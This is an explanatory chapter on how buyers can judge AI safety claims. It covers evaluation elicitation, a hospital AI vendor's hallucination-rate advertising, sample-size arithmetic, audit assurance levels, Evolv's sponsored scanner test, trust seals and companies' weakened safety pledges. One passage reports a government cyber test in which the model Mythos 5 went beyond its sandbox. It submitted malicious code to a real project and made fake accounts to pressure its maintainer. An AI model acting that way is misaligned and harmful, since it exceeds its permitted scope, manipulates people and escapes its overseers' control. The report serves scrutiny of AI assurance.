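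A low score can also reflect a poor test. Getting a model to show what it can do, which researchers call elicitation, may require giving it the right tools and several attempts. Meta's model scored 5% on one set of cyberattack tests, but other researchers raised that to 100% with better elicitation. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it at about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. Someone planning an attack can usually try more than once, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

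Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing the examples of poor elicitation because they were bad, so they show that a low score can be badly wrong but not how often that happens. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test didn't support it.

No one commenting on the post said they spoke for a company. One commenter asked who decides what a good evaluation is. Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate what models can do in practice because real tasks require long-term memory and continued learning. The reports should have included this kind of argument for a threshold so that biologists and security experts could dispute it.

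Researchers have since proposed a checklist called STREAM for such reports, beginning with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with this checklist. All three came out before the checklist, so the comparison can't show whether companies have improved since.

AI companies also began to change their argument for safety in 2025. An August post linked from Stein-Perlman's is titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, meaning that the case for safety now depends on those safeguards. Testers should measure a model's dangerous knowledge if the company says it is safe because it lacks that knowledge, and try to get past the safeguards if the company says they block dangerous answers. Readers of a 2026 report should therefore check which argument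 the company makes before looking at any scores.

### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, an AI company in Dallas, advertised a numerical safety claim that the state of Texas challenged. The company sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. The danger is that a summary may contain a hallucination, a false or misleading statement generated by the AI.

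In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. By November, the company had passed two million summaries, and its *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) gave a rate of less than 0.001% (1 in 100,000), 100 times lower than the August figure.

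If the November rate covered all two million summaries, they contained fewer than 20 severe hallucinations. That is consistent with the August claim of "less than 0.1%". The rate might instead cover only recent summaries or a checked sample. Someone may also have added the percent sign to the later figure by mistake, since the August release's summary points gave the rate as "<.001", which means less than 0.1%. But Pieces went on to advertise "<1 per 100,000", so it evidently stood by the lower figure.

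The claim also changed as others repeated it. D Magazine, a local publication, wrote that "just 0.1 percent of these summaries have errors". It left out the word "severe", which made the claim far stronger than the company's.

The Texas Attorney General's September 2024 press release about a settlement with Pieces confirms that the company advertised a severe hallucination rate of "<1 per 100,000". The state's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, but the press release gives no estimate of the true rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. That is the same number under a different name, so a hospital comparing the two would need to know how "critical"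 differs from "severe".

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, so the settlement doesn't establish that its reported hallucination rate was false. The company maintained that the rate was accurate, and complained that the press release misrepresented an agreement that didn't mention safety. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations. That is a fair point, but it makes a published definition more necessary. Nothing Texas published would let an outsider work out how inaccurate the rate might have been.

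The remedy resembled the rewriting described above. If Pieces advertises such a figure again, it must disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate it.

The advertised claim included a rate and a kind of harm, but no version, date or definition of "severe". It also didn't specify whether Pieces counted errors before or after a person corrected the draft, which matters because the company used human supervision to keep errors down.

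Even the word "hallucination" excludes many errors. When physicians at Stanford University (2026) gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries, 2% had hallucinations, but 20% had inaccuracies and 25% had omissions. One physician judged that a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that the patient had already completed a course of antibiotics, though independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk. That omission would not have counted towards a hallucination rate even if it had harmed someone.

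*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African clinics, reports its result in a way that a reader can interpret. It defines hallucinated content as "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" and reports it in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, with a margin of error from 2.5% to 4.5%. The study doesn't show that Pieces was wrong, since it covers a different task and counts minor errors as well as severe ones. But a reader can tell exactly how the two figures differ only because one of them comes with a definition.

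### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to check for itself a claim that only 1 in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination. It picks summaries at random, has a doctor check each one against the patient's record, and finds no severe hallucinations. How many summaries does it have to check to support the claim?

If the true rate is p, the chance that a single summary is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n summaries are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard, 95% confidence, requires enough cases that a product with a rate of p or worse would get through without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

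(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small

For p = 1/100,000, the answer is about 300,000 summaries. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It also gives the highest plausible rate after n clean cases, which is about 3/n.

| Cases checked without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Compared with 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 times as high |
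| 500 | 0.6% | 600 times as high |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 times as high |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 times as high |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | The same |

Five hundred clean summaries are still compatible with a rate 600 times the one Pieces advertised. The Stanford physicians also reported no severe harm, but with about 100 summaries, this shows only that the rate was probably below 3%.

By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for a proper test, but neither of its 2023 announcements gives the number that someone checked. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. Software could do a first pass, but it would miss some errors. If the checking catches only half of the severe hallucinations, the hospital needs 600,000 clean cases to reach the same confidence.

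The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. In the African study, the AI read "FGC" in a doctor's note as "female genital circumcision", but the doctor meant "fair general condition". A program that misreads an abbreviation may do so in every note that contains it. A clean record from 300,000 summaries at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another hospital whose doctors use different abbreviations.

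A product can fail this test even if the claim is true. If the real rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the hospital should expect about three severe hallucinations in 300,000 summaries and has a 5% chance of finding none. A product with a rate of 1 in a million would pass 74% of the time. If one failure turns up, the hospital can extend the test to a total of about 474,000 summaries, and finding no more failures would give it the same confidence as finding none in 300,000. It should set that rule before the test starts, because someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good could eventually get that result by luck.

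Casting doubt on a claimed rate takes far fewer cases than confirming it. If severe hallucinations occur once in 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 500 is about 0.5%. A hospital that finds one has good reason to doubt the claim, but only if the sample is random and the hospital applies the vendor's definition of "severe". A journalist who collects complaints from thousands of users and prints the worst one has shown that the failure can happen, but has learned little about the rate.

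The school has the same problem with its homework chatbot. It can't run 300,000 conversations, so it can't confirm its own standard of 1 in 100,000. With 500 conversations, it could test a weaker claim, for example that version 4.2 gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1% of the prompts that pupils in distress might write. About 300 randomly chosen prompts without a failure would support that claim.

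## Judging audits, certificates and sponsored tests

A school can't run 300,000 conversations with its homework chatbot, so it has to rely on someone else's test. That is reasonable if the tester was able to find problems and free to report them. Many tests that companies advertise as independent fail at least one of these conditions.

### Questions to ask about an outside test

The credibility of an audit, certificate or sponsored test depends partly on who chose and paid the assessor. A tester who hopes for a second contract has a reason to please the client, even if the fee for the first one doesn't depend on the result. A company's money doesn't make a result false, though, and companies also pay the accountants who audit their books.

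The value of an assessment depends partly on what the assessor could see. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account can find dangerous answers, but can't find out whether the company's own staff have already found worse ones.

Which version did the assessor test, and with which settings? Both should match the product on sale.

A vendor should be able to correct factual errors in a report, but the report loses much of its value if the vendor can also soften the conclusions. In the earlier example, a laboratory passes 90% of safe chatbots and 20% of unsafe ones, and a pass raises the school's estimate that the product is safe from 30% to 66%. Suppose that vendors whose products fail can talk the laboratory into a favourable report one time in ten. A favourable report should then raise the estimate to only 58%. If they succeed half the time, it should raise the estimate to only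 40%.

To find out whether a bad result would have been published, the school can ask to see the publication clause in the assessor's contract. It can also ask the assessor for an example of an unfavourable report about a paying client.

### What four levels of audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits built around questions like these for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI and could benefit from more demand for audits.

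They describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers bring out; policies that staff ignore; any deliberate concealment |
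| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore, in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
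| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors can query several versions of a model and switch some safety filters on and off, but they largely take the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff about how decisions are really made, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. These checks would expose the vendor in the earlier example that took ten tests and published only the one it passed.

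AAL-3 auditors can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and checks for hardware tampering. It is meant for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

An assurance level describes how sure auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a buyer who sees "audited to AAL-2" in an advertisement should ask what the auditors concluded.

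An accurate audit can also mislead people who read too much into it. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. Auditors might examine a company's best-known chatbot but not a riskier model that only the company's staff use. The company might change a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still complete the same task when other software breaks it into steps. Because products change quickly, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to lapse when those conditions change.

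The school's vendor probably builds the homework chatbot on a larger company's model, and the proposal covers only the larger company. Even a thorough audit of that model would not show whether the vendor's settings for teenagers work.

### How far current practice falls short

Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025. They typically tested a model once and seldom looked at how the company made decisions about safety. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies could influence what the evaluators tested, when, and what they published. Some companies didn't name their evaluators.

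The best audits at the time reached only AAL-1, the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but the two highest levels not before 2027.

It is hard to fix the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. Financial auditing is centuries old, yet auditors failed to stop enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still want the company's business next year. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

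Strict rules of this kind can exclude the people who understand these systems best, because they have often worked for the companies and own their shares. The remaining auditors could be independent but unable to find the problems. The proposed compromise would let experts with these ties do specific technical work under an independent lead auditor and require them to disclose what they own. That seems sensible while experts are scarce, provided that someone else writes the conclusions.

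A small vendor can't afford a $300,000 audit, so the lack of one is weak evidence about its product. But if a large company agrees to an audit and then withholds something from the auditors without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to assume the worst about it.

### Evolv's "fully independent" test

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells AI scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets. Its chief executive said the system had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. Evolv's homepage advertised "Weapons-Free Zones".

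In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report on a stadium test of Evolv's scanner, which scored 2.84 out of 3 overall. Evolv presented this as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party".

A private version of the report contained much worse results. It had 52 pages and the public version had 25, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. In 24 walkthroughs, the scanner missed large knives 42% of the time and scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting them. It also missed two very small handguns. With only 24 attempts, the true miss rate for large knives could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but the misses are enough to refute a claim to detect all of them.

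An average can hide one low score. Nineteen scores of 3 and one of 1.3 average 2.9. NCS4's scoring also gave far more weight to features such as working LED lights than to detecting weapons, according to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*.

IPVM, a firm that researches security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test, including a draft contract that names Evolv as the "sponsor". Two people familiar with the costs put the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons with a list price of $10,000 each. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The report then went through at least 14 drafts. In one, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected".

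IPVM isn't neutral. Evolv had refused to let it test the scanner, and the two disagree publicly about how much the public should know about such systems. NCS4 denies that Evolv edited the report directly. It told IPVM that the tracked changes were only feedback, and that the people who scored the test had approved any changes to their comments. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a mediocre score for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it in.

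The public version leaves out the knife results, regardless of who accepted the deletions. NCS4 said that its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities", so Evolv was advertising validation that the tester says it doesn't provide.

Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would show attackers how to beat it, and it offered the private report to customers and potential customers who agreed to keep it confidential. That risk is a good reason to withhold which types of knives get through, but not the fact that many large knives do, which BBC News reported without naming the types. The risk also has no bearing on whether to disclose who paid for the test.

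The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's system for 13 schools the month the public report came out. That October, a student carried a knife into one of the schools and stabbed another student. A source at the school who had seen the security footage said the attacker walked through the scanner, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The superintendent said staff later found three more knives in other schools only because someone reported them. Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". The district put metal detectors in the school where the stabbing happened, but couldn't afford to replace Evolv's scanners in the other 12.

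The scanner's sensitivity is adjustable, so a buyer needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting. When officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, the result was "a 50% false alarm rate", according to the US Federal Trade Commission's press release. The FTC doesn't define the rate there, so it could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the people scanned set off a false alarm. Either way, a scanner that needs so many manual searches loses much of its advantage over a metal detector.

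In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv, partly over the scanner's performance and partly over the "independent" test. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) lists what the FTC alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose: it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences.

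A judge signed the settlement the following month. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Schools and districts that bought scanners between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 could also cancel their contracts, unless they had bought 15 or more scanners or had tried them for at least 30 days before buying. Those that cancelled would not get a refund for the period already covered. Utica's purchase in March appears to have been slightly too early to qualify.

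Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only how it had described them in past marketing. That understates the complaint, which alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Evolv also agreed to pay $15 million to settle investors' claims, some of them about overstated effectiveness, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

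A school considering Evolv's scanner in 2022 could have asked the company for its contract with the tester, the scoring criteria and the full report. Evolv might have refused to share the first two, but that would also have been informative.

### An assessor that published an unwelcome result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that AI companies submit voluntarily. In July 2026, it tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

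AISI disclosed the incident within days. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on 6 August that AISI had also found problems with an OpenAI model, and that neither model was commercially available in the form AISI had tested.

In October, AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers recreated the test in a simulation to see why the model had behaved this way. They found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

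Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It describes what the model did in those nine runs as "unsanctioned actions". It also explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models. The test shows a buyer how the model behaved under these conditions, but not how often a product with its safeguards on would do the same.

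AISI had an interest of its own, because it had left the internet connection on and an explanation that focuses on the model draws some attention away from that mistake. But it also published an account of the incident and of the changes it made to its testing. Neither AISI nor the company would have chosen to advertise this result, unlike the one in Evolv's report.

An assessor that depends on voluntary access can lose it. Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a new version without giving it to AISI for testing (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The timing doesn't show that the incident was the reason. Whatever the reason, AISI's findings about Mythos 5 may not hold for Mythos 5.1.

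### How a lax certificate attracts the wrong applicants

Companies that hold a certificate can be less trustworthy than those that don't. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used 2006 safety ratings for about half a million popular websites and reported that 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

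Most sites with the seal were trustworthy, but the seal was still evidence against a site. By these figures, a trustworthy site was only about 0.45 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to have it. If a badge for chatbots worked the same way, the school, which put the chance that its chatbot is safe at 30%, should lower that estimate to 16% after seeing the badge.

The comparison is imperfect because the ratings covered problems such as spam and unwanted software, whereas the seal was about privacy policies, and a site can follow its privacy policy while sending a lot of spam. Commercial sites might also be more likely both to buy a seal and to send spam, but the gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

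Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the offer attracts the wrong applicants. Suppose a safety seal costs $5,000. A careful vendor with a good reputation would earn only $4,000 more with it, because its customers already trust it. A careless vendor that nobody has heard of would earn $20,000 more. If the certifier approves everyone who pays, only the careless vendor will buy the seal.

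Now suppose the certifier runs a real test, which 90% of careful vendors and 20% of careless ones pass. The careless vendor can expect to gain only $4,000, less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. If customers learn to respect the seal and it becomes worth $10,000 to the careful vendor, that vendor can expect to gain $9,000 and applies. A strict seal can therefore be better evidence than the test behind it, because most careless vendors never take the test.

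A certifier that depends on applicants' fees loses money whenever it turns someone away, so it may be tempted to relax its standards. A buyer can ask the certifier how many applicants it rejected last year and how many seals it withdrew.

### Whether AI labels change trust and choices

A label can raise trust even if people don't know how a product earned it, as the green light did in Pfeuffer's experiment. Such a label would help companies certified under lax standards as much as those certified under strict ones.

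Other experiments have given mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another, by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Research on online shopping is just as inconsistent. One group of researchers found no effect of labels on trust in one study and a strong effect in another years later. Wischnewski's group suggests that labels matter most for products that seem moderately trustworthy, because people have already made up their minds about very good and very bad ones. That would fit both strong and null results, but it was an interpretation after the fact.

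Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people about prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels looked like the European Union's energy labels and graded performance and energy use, not safety. Most people found them easy to understand. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Their trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was. They disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves.

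These interviews can't show how a label would affect parents. The participants had volunteered to talk about AI labels, 11 of the 16 had at least basic engineering experience with AI, and five had worked with one of the researchers. The labels led some participants to pay more attention to energy use. If safety labels have a similar effect, buyers may focus on whatever the label grades. A chatbot with top marks for avoiding insults could seem safe to a parent whose main worry is self-harm.

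There is less evidence about what people choose, apart from the earlier user study of badges for AI systems. Pfeuffer measured trust and intentions, and Fischer and colleagues recorded opinions, so neither study shows whether a label would lead a school to buy a safer chatbot.

### What each type of assurance can show

The table assumes that the assessor reported a good result and that the buyer has read the whole report.

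| Type of assurance | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own test | What the company found, with the method it describes | Unpublished failures; whether the test was hard enough |
| Sponsored test that the vendor helped design and edit | That the product does well on what the vendor chose to measure | Anything the vendor left out or removed |
| Seal from a lax certifier | That the vendor paid the fee | Whether the product is safe; the seal may even be a bad sign |
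| Seal from a strict certifier | That the product met published criteria on a particular date | Dangers outside the criteria; later versions |
| Independent test through an ordinary account | How often the product fails on the cases tested | Rare failures; what the company knows internally |
| Test by a government institute | That the version supplied showed no dangerous ability or conduct under the test conditions | The product as sold; versions the company doesn't submit |
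| AAL-1 audit | That a few weeks of standard tests found no obvious problem | Whether the company's own statements are true |
| AAL-2 audit | That staff followed the company's safety policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; deliberate fraud |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, once feasible | That serious concealment is unlikely | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

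## Checking kept promises and what the company stands to lose

An outside test covers one version of a product. A school that will depend on a company for years, through many versions, can also check whether the company kept its earlier promises and ask what the company would lose if its current claims were false.

### Comparing a promise with what the company did

Checking a promise starts with its original wording and date, because later summaries tend to leave out the conditions. The next step is to work out what the company would have had to do to keep the promise, and to look for signs that it did, preferably from someone outside the company. It may not be possible to call the promise kept or broken, because some companies withdraw a promise before it falls due and others publish too little for anyone to tell.

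OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This goes beyond making recommendations, but a committee can have that authority without ever using it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had published about keeping the commitments.

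They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if those documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

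The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple came last with four. Anthropic had 24, but the researchers initially disagreed about nearly a quarter of the scores, so a one-point lead is no reason to prefer OpenAI.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average here was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (A table in the same paper gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with nothing.)

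A zero may mean that a company disclosed nothing, not that it broke its commitment. The study scores public disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may also withhold details to avoid helping thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

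Scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or images got all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, as many as Apple earned in total. Without those four indicators, the average falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

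Companies' own accounts of their compliance need the same scrutiny. Salesforce said it rewards outsiders who report weaknesses, but didn't specify that the rewards cover its AI systems, so it got no point. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it says fulfil them. The page gives critics specific claims to check, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

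### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a wider range of conduct. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, news reports, other organisations' research and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

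| Company | Overall grade | Score (4.3 is an A+) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
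| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Safety frameworks" are a company's published rules for handling dangerous models, and "existential safety" is its preparation for AI that could escape human control. A parent would care most about "current harms", but even that grade combines benchmark results with privacy, watermarking and military work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

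The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. When it published an edition in 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards (Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*). Low grades for every company support that argument. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the experts have serious concerns about advanced AI.

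The institute's views can affect the companies' order as well as their grades. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A third rewards leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may have worse practices, or they may have given the experts less to praise. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much these indicators mattered.

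Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair complaint about some indicators, though it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true, so its index shares the main weakness of the White House study.

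### The weakened promises to pause

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels. Readers can check this by comparing the companies' old and new policies, without relying on the experts' opinions.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which safeguards it needed before building more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

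Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help, since the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

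Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, mostly accept this argument. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. A promise to pause also gives a company a reason not to admit that it has reached that level. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic added regular risk reports that cover some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and note that the company still largely assesses its own work.

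Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels where the strictest requirements would have applied, which would mean it withdrew the promise rather than broke it. People who had relied on the promise may not care about the difference. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic, who had apparently heard about the promise but not its caveats, wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company.

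OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Only the announcement is easy for an outsider to verify.

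### Ranking signals by what they would cost an unsafe company

A promise that a company can withdraw is still worth more than a slogan, because withdrawing it attracts criticism. As with the costly signals discussed earlier, a signal's value depends mainly on how much more an unsafe company would lose by sending it than a safe one would. The table starts with the signals that companies lose least by sending.

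| Signal | What it would cost an unsafe company | How the company can limit that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | No more than it costs a safe one | It has no need to |
| Revocable policy | Criticism when it breaks or drops the policy | Add exceptions, or change the policy before it applies |
| Published bad results | Customers, because it has worse results to publish | Publish only minor faults |
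| Delayed or withheld release | Sales, because its models need more fixing | Call an ordinary delay a safety measure |
| Contractual warranty | A payment each time the product causes harm | Cap the payments or define harm narrowly |
| Statement carrying legal liability | Damages or penalties if the statement is misleading | Use vague wording |

The order is approximate. Withholding a valuable model for a year can cost a company more than a warranty with a low cap, and an unenforced law costs it nothing.

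OpenAI's line from the April article, "Safety is a key part of the experience", is a slogan that any competitor could copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example of a revocable policy. Version 3.1 took effect five weeks after version 3.0. Frequent changes can be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but they make the current text a poor guide to what the company will do next year. OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". A company has less freedom to drop commitments that a law requires.

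OpenAI also admitted to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier, but didn't give the same advice to competitors that had disclosed nothing. If critics fault only the companies that disclose such problems, companies have a reason to disclose less.

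Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The restriction probably cost the company sales. Anthropic also suspended Fable 5, a safeguarded successor released in June 2026, but that isn't evidence of the company's caution because the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension within days of the release.

Giving up a contract can cost as much as delaying a product. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the government also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep those two limits, but much weaker evidence about anything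 else, including how its chatbot treats teenagers.

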